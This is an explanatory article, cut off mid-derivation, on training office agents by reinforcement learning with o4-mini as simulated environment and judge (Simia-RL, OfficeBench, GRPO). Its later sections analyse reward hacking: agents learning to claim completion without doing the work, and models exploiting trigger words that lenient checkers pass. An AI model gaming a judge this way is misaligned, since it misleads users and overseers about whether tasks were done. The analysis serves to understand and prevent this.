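# Training office agents by reinforcement learning with a language model as simulated environment and judge

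## Office agents, reinforcement learning and the software they need

An office agent is a language model that does clerical work through software, such as reading calendars, sending e-mail, editing spreadsheets and converting documents. Developers can improve such an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a training program makes the behaviour from high-scoring attempts more likely. Each attempt needs applications that respond to the agent's actions and a way to decide whether the agent finished the task. Conventional programs usually provide both. Researchers have recently tried using a second language model instead, which writes the responses that the applications would have given, then reads the record of the attempt and scores it. Whether the agent learns to do office work or only learns habits that another language model accepts depends on how often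 the second model is wrong, and in which direction.

### A task across calendar and e-mail

*OFFICEBENCH* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a set of test tasks for office agents, includes the task "Send emails to the participants of the meeting today." The agent works through tool calls, which are short structured texts that each name an operation and its arguments. An ordinary program reads each call and runs the operation. To find the participants, the agent first requests a list of the user's calendar events, which the program returns as text. The agent then switches to the e-mail application and makes one send call for each participant, with a sender, a recipient and the content. A last call submits the task.

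The state is everything the applications store at a given moment, such as calendar entries, mailboxes and files. Sending a message changes the state, but listing events does not. Wang and colleagues use "state" more narrowly, for the application that is currently open. The observation is the text returned after an action, and the trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with its actions and observations. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action from what it has seen so far, which here is the language model with its current weights. The reward is the trajectory's score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.

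Checking an agent's trajectory and checking the final state can give opposite verdicts on the same attempt. If an agent says it has written to everybody but one message was never sent, a reader of the trajectory may pass the attempt while a program that inspects the mailboxes fails it.

### The loop as a decision process

The standard formal description of this loop is a partially observable Markov decision process. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) writes it for tool-calling agents as a tuple

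$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{R}, \gamma, \mathcal{O} \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, which are either tool calls or ordinary text. $\mathcal{P}$ gives the probability of each next state, $\mathcal{R}$ gives the rewards, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state; for example, it cannot see who is coming to the meeting until it lists the calendar events.

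One step of the loop then looks like this, with $h_t$ for everything the agent has done and seen up to step $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with weights $\theta$:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{P}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent chooses an action based on its history, the applications move to a new state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. OfficeBench puts the whole history of actions and their results into the prompt at every step.

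In principle a reward could arrive after every action. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* uses only the final reward $r_\tau$ of each trajectory $\tau$, and the aim of training is to make its average as large as possible:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[r_\tau]$$

This keeps the set-up simple, but a trajectory of thirty tool calls receives a single 1 or 0, and the training program cannot identify from that number which call went wrong.

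### Imitation first, then comparison within a group

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example trajectories one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The examples contain prompts and tool output as well as the agent's turns. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) masked everything except the agent's turns, so that their models learned to act rather than to predict what a calendar returns. SFT teaches the format of the tool calls and a plausible order of work, but the quality of the examples limits how well the model can perform.

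Reinforcement learning takes over from there. The algorithm that matters most for office agents trained in simulation is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced. For each task the current policy makes a group of $G$ separate attempts, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attempt $i$ then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

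$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token in attempt $i$ gets the same advantage. The update makes those tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, the update clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, and a penalty term keeps the policy close to a reference model. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the agent, to estimate the expected reward of an attempt. GRPO drops that network and instead compares each attempt's reward with those of other attempts at the same task.

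Suppose an agent tries the meeting task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. In general, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. A single success among eight attempts therefore gets about +2.65, and a single failure about −2.65. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as a bias of the method, since dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on tasks where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

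When all eight attempts get the same reward, the numerator is zero for each of them and the agent learns nothing from the task. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) notes.) This is one good reason to do SFT first, because a model that cannot yet form a valid tool call will fail every attempt, and GRPO needs differences in reward within a group. SFT is not always necessary, though. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained search agents by reinforcement learning from base models, without a supervised warm-up for the agent, and these did about as well as agents that started from instruction-tuned models.

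Sun and colleagues also computed the update only on the agent's own tokens. Their agent's trajectories, like those of office agents, contain observations between the actions, and training on text the agent did not write can make learning unstable.

### OfficeBench and its checks

OfficeBench contains 300 tasks and nine applications: Word, Excel, PDF, calendar, e-mail, text recognition for images, a shell for typed commands, a ChatGPT query tool, and a "System" application for switching between the others and submitting the task. Of these tasks, 93 need one application, 95 need two and 112 need three. Many of the three-application tasks extend two-application ones. In one two-application task, the agent must schedule a training session for everybody listed in a spreadsheet and create the calendar events. The three-application version also requires it to e-mail the details to each participant.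 The agent can use only the operations of the open application, plus those for switching applications and submitting the task. An attempt fails if the agent repeats the same operation five times in a row, and it stops after at most 50 steps.

OfficeBench's applications are simpler than their names suggest. The benchmark runs in a Docker container (an isolated, disposable copy of a small computer system), where Python libraries operate on ordinary files. Each e-mail is a file in the user's mail folder, and each user's calendar is a single file. The state is therefore a directory tree. After the agent submits, the benchmark saves the whole tree and runs a check written for that task.

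The checks come in three kinds. Exact matching compares the agent's file, or one cell of it, with a reference answer, for example when the task is to enter an exam score. Fuzzy matching searches for certain strings. To check a meeting on Bob's calendar, for example, it searches for the right start and end times and the word "meeting". Where many answers are correct, a short piece of code tests the conditions. If the task is to find a time when Alice and Bob are both free, the code checks that the meeting is in both calendars and overlaps with nothing else.

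Some of these checks are loose. One task asks for a PDF summary of a notification image, but the check that Wang and colleagues list tests only whether a file with the right name exists, so an empty file would pass. Another asks the agent to copy only the records about the user's own car, and the check tests that the word "Civic" appears and "BMW" does not. Inspecting the final files has a great advantage over reading the trajectory, because an agent cannot pass just by claiming to have done something, but it can still reward poor work.

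In the original tests, GPT-4 Omni (GPT-4o), the best model on this benchmark in mid-2024, passed 47% of all tasks and 21.4% of those with three applications, while two computer science graduate students passed 93.3%. Those model scores are out of date. Li and colleagues list GPT-5 at 84.3% on two-application tasks and 76.4% on three-application tasks. They list GPT-4o at 74.5% and 50.9%, where Wang and colleagues had 60.0% and 21.4%. Most of the percentages in the newer table correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 51 and 55, not 95 and 112, so Li and colleagues probably tested on a subset. Scores from the two papers should not be ranked together, and on sets of that size a single task changes the score by nearly two percentage points.

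*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), one of two other benchmarks that recur in work on simulated training, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. A language model plays the customer. In the retail and airline tasks, the agent succeeds only if the final database is correct and it has told the customer everything the task requires (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026).

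*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model makes the right tool calls, largely by comparing the grammatical structure of each call with the expected one. For multi-turn tasks, it also checks the stored state after each turn, according to *bfcl v3*, EvalScope's guide to the third version.

### What executable environments cost

An executable environment is software, real or purpose-built, that runs the agent's actions and stores their effects. τ²-bench shows how much work building one can take. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues first had a language model draft a requirements document, then a database layout, the functions, a mock database and tests, and they corrected the code by hand until every test passed. They did the same for a mock telephone that the customer uses. Each task then needed functions that create the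 problem, functions that solve it and assertions about the final state. They used a program to confirm that the solution works and that no task counts as solved before its last step. The rules for the agent came next, followed by another round of manual corrections. This work produced many tasks, because 15 groups of small problems combine into 2,285.

Other projects took more work. Wang and colleagues estimate that annotating OSWorld, a benchmark built on full desktop simulators, took around 1,800 hours of human work, and they offer their own file-based design as a less laborious alternative. Li and colleagues call building environments "heavy" and "brittle", but they don't quantify the effort. Their argument is also somewhat weaker now that language models write much of the code for such environments, as in the τ²-bench procedure.

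Resetting the software between attempts is a separate problem, and reinforcement learning requires many resets. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, which is only fair if each attempt starts from the same state. Sixteen attempts at the meeting task need sixteen identical calendars and sixteen clean mailboxes, and the next task needs sixteen more. Resetting is easy with small files in a container. It may not be possible with a commercial mail service or a company's booking system, since nobody can recall a message once an outside recipient has received it. Live services also charge per request, and Sun and colleagues note that training a search agent can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

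### Language models in place of tools

Researchers first had language models simulate tools to produce training examples and to test safety. ToolAlpaca, a 2023 project, built a collection of tool-use examples in a simulation with several agents, according to Li and colleagues. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, examines when agents leak private data or lose their users' money. Testing for such failures usually means implementing the tools, building a sandbox and setting up each risky situation by hand. Their system, ToolEmu, has a language model emulate the execution of the tools instead. Using 36 toolkits and 144 test cases, Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that even the safest agent they tested failed in 23.9% of cases, according to their evaluator. Imperfect emulation is tolerable in safety testing because a person can review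 an alarming case and discard it. Reinforcement learning has no such review, so the emulator's errors affect the agent's weights.

ZeroSearch brought the substitution into reinforcement learning by replacing Google during training with a language model that writes five short documents in response to each query. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned this simulator on real queries and results so that it could produce useful or useless documents on demand, and they raised the share of useless ones as training went on. The reward came from the overlap between the agent's answer and a known correct one, not from a language model's judgment. Every agent used Google in the final tests.

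A small agent of 3 billion parameters averaged 8.8 over seven question-answering sets without reinforcement learning and 32.8 after training against Google. Training against a fine-tuned simulator gave 34.5 when the simulator had 14 billion parameters and 30.5 when it had 3 billion, so most of the benefit remained without Google. The largest simulator's lead over Google seems to come more from control over difficulty than from better documents, because the score fell to 32.6 when Sun and colleagues fixed the share of useless documents at one half. The simulator's prompt also contained the correct answer to the question, which no search engine has. The simulator occupied four graphics processors in addition to the four that trained the agent.

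A search engine is also easy to imitate because a query changes nothing, so each set of results can stand alone. Office tools have to keep track of changes. If the agent moves a meeting to three o'clock, the calendar must show it at three from then on, and any mail the agent sends must appear in the outbox. A language model that simulates the calendar has no stored calendar to consult unless someone provides one, so it must stay consistent with the text of the trajectory so far.

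τ²-bench offers a hint of how much a real state helps, from the simulation of people. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% in the language model that plays the customer in the older retail tasks, with 12% critical errors. In telecom, where the customer's telephone is a program and the model can only report what that telephone shows, the rates were 16% and 6%. The two domains differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

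In 2025, Li and colleagues extended simulated training to office tools with Simia-RL, in which a language model writes the tool responses and sets the reward. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* followed in April 2026 with an 8-billion-parameter simulator, small enough for a laboratory to run on its own machines.

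## One training run, step by step

Simia-RL replaces both the office software and its checks with calls to a single language model. Li and colleagues at the University of Washington, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University released it in November 2025. In their office experiment, the agent is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's open model with 7 billion parameters. OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini acts as both simulator and judge, with a different prompt for each role. An ordinary training program passes text between the agent and o4-mini and updates the agent's weights. No calendar or mail program runs during training. After training, the agent scored about seven percentage points higher on OfficeBench's multi-application tasks.

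### Imitating invented office work

Reinforcement learning started from an agent already trained to imitate simulated trajectories. To make these, Li and colleagues took 76 OfficeBench tasks that need only one application, each with a trajectory that o4-mini had produced in the executable benchmark. A language model first checked whether each trajectory was complete, logical and correctly formatted. GPT-5 and o4-mini then used the trajectories that passed as examples for generating new ones. Each call produced an entire trajectory, including the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the observations. For office work, Li and colleagues instructed the models to invent a different task that naturally extends the example to several applications.

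A program then repaired small formatting errors in the tool calls, such as a missing bracket, and threw out trajectories that used tools not on the list. The 76 examples yielded about 30,000 trajectories, roughly 400 for each. The program can't catch errors in content, such as a spreadsheet total that doesn't add up, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the data remain "bounded by the synthesizer's semantic correctness".

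During reinforcement learning, o4-mini no longer writes both sides. The agent chooses each action, and o4-mini writes only what comes back.

### The simulator's prompt

Each time the agent acts, the training program fills in a template and sends it to o4-mini. For office tasks, the template that Li and colleagues print contains:

- the name of the open application, or a note that none is open
- the available applications, with the exact format of every allowed action
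- some guidance on how to respond
- "testbed data" for the task
- instructions for simulating the action
- the task, the history so far and the new action

The instructions begin with a validity check. An action is invalid if it belongs to the wrong application, has a name that is not on the list or lacks a required parameter. In that case, o4-mini should return a failure without simulating anything. The template repeats this rule three times in slightly different words. If the action is valid, o4-mini simulates a realistic result. Either way, the reply contains a `success` field, which is true or false, and an `observation` field, which explains in text what happened.

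The check matters because agents often call operations that do not exist. Wang and colleagues found this when they analysed failures on OfficeBench, even when the prompt listed only the few operations of the open application. Some agents, for example, tried to edit a PDF directly, although OfficeBench requires them to convert it to a Word document, edit that and convert it back. An environment written as a program returns an error because it has no code for such an operation. A language model simulating the environment could easily report that the edit succeeded, and the agent would then learn to use an operation that no application offers.

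Errors in the list can make the check fail, however. One of the prompts that Wang and colleagues print names the calendar's delete operation `create_event`, while another correctly names it `delete_event`. A simulator that followed the faulty list exactly would reject a correct deletion. The simulator's instructions also cover missing parameters but not extra ones. For example, OfficeBench's `create_event` has no field for attendees. If the agent adds an attendee anyway, o4-mini has to choose whether to reject the call, ignore the extra field or report that it has sent an invitation.

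The template also gives the simulator the agent's task. A real calendar receives a meeting's start and end times but not its purpose. Because o4-mini has the task, it can write observations that steer the agent towards the goal, which may speed up learning but gives the agent help it won't get from real software.

The variable names in the template suggest that ordinary code tracks the open application and the history. Nothing in the template indicates a stored calendar or mailbox that changes as the agent works. When the agent asks for a list of events, o4-mini therefore has to combine the original task data with every change in the history. If it only copies the original entries, any event the agent has created will be missing from the list.

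### The judge's prompt

When the agent finishes the task or reaches the turn limit, the training program calls o4-mini again, this time as judge. The office version of the judge prompt has only one slot, for the complete interaction history, so the task presumably appears at the start of that history.

Li and colleagues instruct the judge to determine whether the outcome would meet the requirements if the applications carried out all the actions. They also tell it not to pass an attempt just because the agent claimed to have finished. The judge returns four fields: its reasoning, the key evidence from the history, a verdict of true or false, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The language model generates these fields in order, so the reasoning and evidence can influence the verdict.

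The reward is 1 if the verdict is true and 0 if false. Li and colleagues don't describe using the confidence in training, so a pass with confidence 0.55 appears to get the same reward as one with 0.99.

The judge also grades attempts that run out of turns, so an agent that has done all the work but never submits it can still earn a 1.

### Settings

Li and colleagues give the following configuration for the office experiment. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and a rollout is one attempt at a task.

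| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training tasks | OfficeBench tasks with one application |
| Test tasks | OfficeBench tasks with two or three applications |
| Simulator and judge | o4-mini, temperature 1.0, up to 60,000 tokens of context |
| Reward | 1 for success, 0 for failure |
| Rollouts per task | 16 |
| GRPO steps | 64, after SFT |
| Agent's temperature | 0.7 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Weight of the penalty for leaving the reference model | 0.001 |
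| Turn limit | 40 in the text, 25 in the table of settings |
| Hardware | eight A100 graphics processors |

The two turn limits contradict each other, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. OfficeBench itself allows 50 steps. The length limits are also hard to reconcile, since the text sets a maximum context of 12,000 tokens but the table allows responses of up to 16,384. The turn limit probably has little effect on what the agent learns from single-application tasks, which usually take few actions. Anyone repeating the experiment still needs to know it, because it also limits the cost.

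Each turn can require one call to the simulator, and each attempt requires one call to the judge. Sixteen attempts at one task therefore take at most 400 simulator calls with a 25-turn limit, or 640 with a 40-turn limit, plus 16 judge calls. If each step covers only one task, the maximum over 64 steps is 26,624 calls with the lower limit and 41,984 with the higher one. Li and colleagues do not state how many tasks each step covered, so the real maximum may be several times higher. Most attempts will end well before the turn limit.

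### A meeting, a lunch break and an e-mail

The following episode is fictional, but its tool calls use the formats that Wang and colleagues print. It needs two applications, like the easier of the tasks on which Li and colleagues tested their agent. (Their reinforcement learning tasks needed only one.)

It is 10 a.m. on Friday, 1 May 2020, the date in OfficeBench's example prompts, and the agent works for a user called Bob. The task is to find half an hour between 12:00 and 14:00 today when Bob is free, add a budget meeting with Carol to his calendar, and e-mail Carol the time. The task data lists a lunch break for Bob from 12:00 to 13:00.

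The agent first switches to the calendar. The simulator's template shows that no application is open yet, and o4-mini finds the switching operation on the list of allowed actions. It sets the flag to true and writes that the switch succeeded. From now on, the template lists the calendar as the open application.

A careful assistant would list Bob's events next. This agent books a slot right away:

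`{'app': 'calendar', 'action': 'create_event', 'user': 'Bob', 'summary': 'Budget meeting', 'time_start': '2020-05-01 12:30:00', 'time_end': '2020-05-01 13:00:00'}`

The action passes the validity check because the application is right, the name is on the list and no parameter is missing. But the task data includes a lunch break, so o4-mini sets the flag to false and writes that the meeting would overlap with Bob's lunch, which ends at 13:00. The agent repeats the call for 13:00 to 13:30, and o4-mini writes that the calendar has a new event.

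The agent then switches to the e-mail application and sends Carol a message with the new time. In OfficeBench, this call has fields for the sender, recipient, subject and content. After o4-mini reports success, the agent ends the attempt with `finish_task` and the answer "None", the format for tasks that are not questions. The attempt takes six actions.

The judge then receives the history. It might reason that the agent moved the meeting out of the lunch break, entered it within the permitted hours and told Carol. It could cite the success messages from the calendar and the e-mail application as evidence. It returns a verdict of true with a confidence of, say, 0.95, and the training program records a reward of 1.

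Li and colleagues describe a similar case from their own training, in which the simulator reported a clash with a lunch break and the agent corrected itself and earned the reward. The executable version of OfficeBench gave the agent only short, fixed failure messages. Li and colleagues offer this difference as an explanation of why their agent learned more from the simulator than from the real environment. This is plausible, since a specific message is easier to act on than a generic one, but it rests on a single case.

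The same helpfulness could also lead the agent to book without checking the calendar and wait to be told of a conflict. Wang and colleagues describe `create_event` as creating an event for a user and mention no check for conflicts. Where a task requires a free slot, the benchmark tests for overlaps after the agent has submitted, so in the real application the agent has to check the calendar before booking. If the real calendar accepts the booking at 12:30, an agent that hasn't learned to do this will e-mail that time to Carol and fail the final check.

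### Sixteen verdicts, one update

Suppose the agent attempts this task sixteen times and the judge passes four attempts. The success rate is 4/16 = 0.25, the same as for two successes in eight attempts, so each pass again gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Li and colleagues do not specify which form of the standard deviation they used. If the program divides the sum of squared deviations by fifteen instead of sixteen, as some statistical software does by default, the advantages become about +1.68 and −0.56.

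Because all tokens in an attempt share one advantage, the blind booking at 12:30 in the episode above gets +1.73, just like the corrected booking and the e-mail to Carol. GRPO can separate good actions from bad ones only by comparing attempts. If all sixteen begin by switching to the calendar, the four positive advantages and the twelve negative ones cancel out:

$$4 \times 1.73 - 12 \times 0.58 \approx 0$$

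The switch becomes neither more nor less likely, at least if the attempts are equally long. (Many implementations give the tokens of long and short attempts different weights.)

Now suppose that all four successful attempts booked without checking the calendar and recovered after the simulator warned of a conflict. Eight of the failures also booked blindly, and the other four checked the calendar first but then left out the e-mail. Blind booking gets a total of 4 × 1.73 − 8 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and checking first gets about −2.3. The update would favour blind booking, even though checking first is the better practice and did not cause the failures. Such coincidences tend to average out over more attempts and tasks, but not if the simulator reliably warns about conflicts, because checking first then brings no benefit and takes an extra turn.

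The table of settings lists an upper clipping value of 0.28. In the usual form of the algorithm, this means that once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen 28% above its value under the old policy, raising it further does not increase the training objective.

The sixteen attempts are also harder to compare because o4-mini writes its responses at a temperature of 1.0. Even if two attempts have identical task data and make exactly the same booking, one may get a reply about the lunch break and the other a confirmation. Conventional programs usually return the same result when they start from the same files, but in Simia-RL some of the differences in reward within a group come from the simulator's random choices and not from anything the agent did differently.

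### Task data in the prompt

Li and colleagues write in their abstract that language models can simulate realistic feedback "without access to actual testbed data or APIs". An API (application programming interface) is the set of calls through which one program uses another. But the office template has a slot labelled as the task's testbed data. The label matches the layout of OfficeBench, where Wang and colleagues tell their agents to look for a task's files in the directory `/testbed/data`.

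The slot may have been empty in some runs, but it is hard to see how office tasks could work with the slot empty. Suppose the agent has to add Bob's exam score to an existing spreadsheet. Without the spreadsheet, the simulator has to make up the other students, their scores and the column layout, and at a temperature of 1.0 it will make up different ones for every attempt. For the meeting in the example, it would have to make up Bob's whole schedule for the day.

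The method saves less work on office tasks than the abstract suggests. It removes the need to write or run the code behind the calendar, but someone still has to produce the calendar entries, e-mails and documents for each task. For OfficeBench, Wang and colleagues had already created this material using random number generators, text from ChatGPT and files converted from web pages. The 76 example trajectories for supervised fine-tuning also came from the executable benchmark. A developer training an agent for an entirely new application would have neither the task material nor the example trajectories.

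In the main text, Li and colleagues write that o4-mini's prompt includes a reference trajectory, an example of how an attempt at a task can go. The printed office template has no slot with that name, although the slot for guidance on responses might contain a trajectory.

### A verdict without stored files

After an attempt on OfficeBench, a program opens Bob's calendar file and looks for the meeting. A simulated attempt leaves no file to open, so the judge has only the history, in which o4-mini wrote every observation. In the example, the only evidence that Carol received an e-mail is a sentence that o4-mini wrote earlier in its role as simulator.

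The judge gets the simulator's observations but not the reasoning behind them, and the office version of the judge's prompt has no slot for the task data either. This matters most when the simulator overlooks something. Suppose o4-mini, as the simulator, misses the lunch break and confirms the booking at 12:30. The history now contains a valid call, a confirmation and an e-mail with the matching time. Unless the agent listed Bob's events, nothing in the history mentions lunch, so the judge cannot detect the conflict and will probably pass the attempt. A stronger judge with the same prompt would lack the same information.

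The warning about the agent's claims does not help here. It covers an agent that announces success without having done the work, a common source of false successes. The judge can catch this if the history lacks the necessary action, for example when the agent claims to have written to Carol but never made the call. The printed prompt contains no similar warning about the observations, and a judge that distrusted them would have little other evidence.

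Using one model as both simulator and judge adds another risk. If o4-mini has wrongly learned that calendars send invitations automatically, it may write an observation in which the invitation has been sent, then accept that observation when judging. Using a different model as judge might expose the mistake, though models trained on similar text often make the same errors. How often this happens in practice has to be measured, because it can't be determined from the prompts alone.

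### The customer-service variant

For τ²-bench, where the agent talks with customers, Li and colleagues used different prompts. They trained on APIGen-MT, which has about 5,000 customer-service conversations with tool calls, roughly 1,500 about airlines and 3,500 about retail. In this setup, o4-mini simulates the customer as well as the tools and decides when the conversation is over.

The simulator's prompt contains the company's rules, the conversation so far, the agent's latest message and a reference conversation. If the agent calls a tool, o4-mini first checks the format and returns an error if it is wrong. It then responds with a related result from the reference conversation, or makes up a reasonable one if there is none. When the agent is waiting for the customer, o4-mini writes the customer's next message based on the reference conversation.

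In an example from Li and colleagues, the agent requests the profile of a customer called Nina Cho, which nobody requested in the reference conversation. In its reasoning, o4-mini notes this, takes what it can from the reservation details and fills in the rest with "plausible data". The resulting profile has a street address, a date of birth and a credit card. If the agent later has to verify Nina Cho's date of birth, the invented date counts as the correct answer.

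A reference conversation keeps the simulator close to recorded facts as long as the agent takes roughly the same route. An agent that tries something new, as reinforcement learning is supposed to encourage, leaves the recorded part sooner and gets more invented data. The office template, by contrast, supports any route through a task if its data slot contains all of the task's files, but it gives o4-mini no example of how the applications respond.

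The judge's prompt for customer service has slots for the company's rules and the conversation. Its criteria are stricter than those for office tasks. A malformed tool call should lead to a reward of 0, and so should a breach of the rules, even if the customer got what they asked for. The simulator has a recorded reference conversation that shows how the customer's request was dealt with, but the judge's prompt has no slot for it. The judge therefore has to decide whether the agent's solution was correct without that reference.

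## What simulator and judge errors do to learning, by calculation

The simulator and the judge both work from text alone, so each will sometimes be wrong about what the real applications would have done. Simple arithmetic shows that the number of these errors matters less for learning than whether the agent's behaviour can cause them.

### Errors unrelated to the agent's behaviour

Suppose the agent really completes a share $p$ of its attempts. The judge has a false-positive rate $a$, the share of failed attempts that it passes, and a false-negative rate $b$, the share of successful attempts that it fails. The agent earns rewards from the successes that the judge recognises and from the failures that it lets through:

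$$\mathbb{E}[r] = p(1-b) + (1-p)a = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay the same whatever the agent does, the expected reward is linear in $p$. It increases with $p$ as long as $a+b$ is below 1, so a policy that succeeds more often also earns more. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.07$, a policy with $p = 0.30$ earns 0.314 and one with $p = 0.40$ earns 0.402. The judge's errors shrink the difference from 0.10 to 0.088 but preserve the order.

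GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant $a$ and leaves the factor $1-a-b$. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic rewards, identifies this factor as the Youden index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. The verdicts contain no information about success when the factor is zero, and training favours failure when it is negative.

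GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and this makes the two kinds of error unequal. Write $q$ for the expected reward above. In a large group, a true success gets on average this fraction of the advantage that a perfect judge would give it:

$$(1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}$$

The same expression is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth. On a hard task that the agent solves in 10% of attempts, a judge that wrongly fails 10% of the successes, and makes no other mistakes, leaves 94% of the advantage. A judge that instead wrongly passes 10% of the failures leaves only 69%, because failures are so common that the false passes (9% of all attempts) nearly equal the real ones (10%). On a task that the agent solves 90% of the time, the 94% and 69% swap.

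Experiments with deliberately corrupted rewards mostly fit this picture. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4 on six benchmarks after GRPO with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives, and 46.8 with 10% false positives. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, flipped some of the verdicts at random, and averaged the results over five runs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model solved 20.8% of problems after training with correct verdicts. With $1-a-b$ at only 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

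When error rates of this kind are known, the rewards can be corrected for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes training with 10% false positives (rate $a$) and 20% false negatives (rate $b$). One of its two corrections subtracts $a$ from each reward and divides the result by $1-a-b$, which restores the expected reward to $p$. With either correction, agents did better than with uncorrected rewards and almost as well as agents trained on error-free rewards.

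Large amounts of random error sometimes do little harm. Gupta and Joshi report that one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though the formula still gives a positive factor of 0.4. The formula gives the average direction of an update, and a training run can become unstable for other reasons.

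### When the agent can cause the error

The calculation above assumes that the judge passes every kind of failure equally often, which is unlikely when the judge is a language model reading a trajectory. The model may well pass a failed run that ends with a confident report more often than one that ends by admitting the mail was never sent, even if the agent did the same work in both.

Compare two policies under the judge from the first example. The honest one has $p = 0.30$ and earns 0.314. The other does no work and announces that it has finished, so its true success rate is 0 and its expected reward is just the rate at which the judge passes such announcements, $a_{\text{claim}}$. It earns more than the honest policy when

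$$a_{\text{claim}} > a + (1-a-b)\,p = 0.314$$

A judge that accepts one in three empty claims therefore ranks the two policies in the wrong order. The threshold rises with the agent's success rate, from 0.138 when it succeeds in 10% of attempts to 0.578 when it succeeds in 60%, so the risk is greatest on hard tasks and early in training.

GRPO compares individual attempts, so an agent can shift gradually from honest work to empty claims. Suppose a group of sixteen attempts has twelve honest ones, of which the judge passes four, and four empty claims, of which it passes two. With six passes in sixteen, each pass has an advantage of +1.29 and each failure −0.77. The advantages add up to about +1.0 for the empty claims and about −1.0 for the honest attempts, so after the update, empty claims make up a larger share of the next group. If the judge passes nearly all empty claims, the agent eventually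 receives a reward of 1 on every attempt. All advantages are then zero, and the reward no longer moves the agent back toward honest work.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that shows both sides of the threshold. Researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly passed any answer containing a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a clean checker. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which makes sense because it could earn far more than 0.5 by solving the problems. An office agent with $p = 0.30$ would gain from the same trigger. In these experiments, the damage grew with the extra reward from the trigger and with how often the model produced it before training, so an error that the agent never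 triggers does no harm.

A lenient judge weakens the incentive to do the task even when the agent isn't trying to exploit it. If the judge passes 40% of all failures, an agent earns an average reward of 0.40 for doing nothing, and honest work at $p = 0.30$ adds only 0.16, compared with 0.26 under the stricter judge. A fairly small bonus for confident wording can then exceed the gain from doing the work. False negatives also reduce the reward for honest work, but they are much harder to exploit than false positives, which reward failures. An agent can learn to avoid false negatives, for example by laying out its results in the way the judge prefers, but it still has to complete the task to benefit.

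The average error rate before training is a poor predictor of this danger. One judge might pass a random 10% of failures, while another passes every failure with a confident closing statement, which the untrained agent writes in 10% of its failures. Both have $a = 0.10$ when tested on the untrained agent's trajectories. With the first judge, the rate stays at 10% and learning slows a little. With the second, the agent can learn to write the closing statement every time, which raises the rate towards 100%.

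### How far simulated and real rewards can differ

So far we have assumed a perfect simulator. With an imperfect one, the agent may earn rewards in situations that the real applications would never produce. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's simulation-to-reality gap as its score in simulation minus its score in the real environment. If the only reward is a final one between 0 and 1, the gap has a simple upper limit.

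Let $R_{\text{sim}}$ be the average reward that the judge gives in simulation, and $R_{\text{real}}$ the average that a correct check would give on the real applications. For any trajectory $\tau$, let $f(\tau)$ be the probability that the real applications would end up in a correct state after exactly those actions and observations. Averaging $f$ over simulated trajectories gives a quantity that lies between the two, in the sense that it uses the simulator's responses but correct verdicts. Splitting the gap at that point gives

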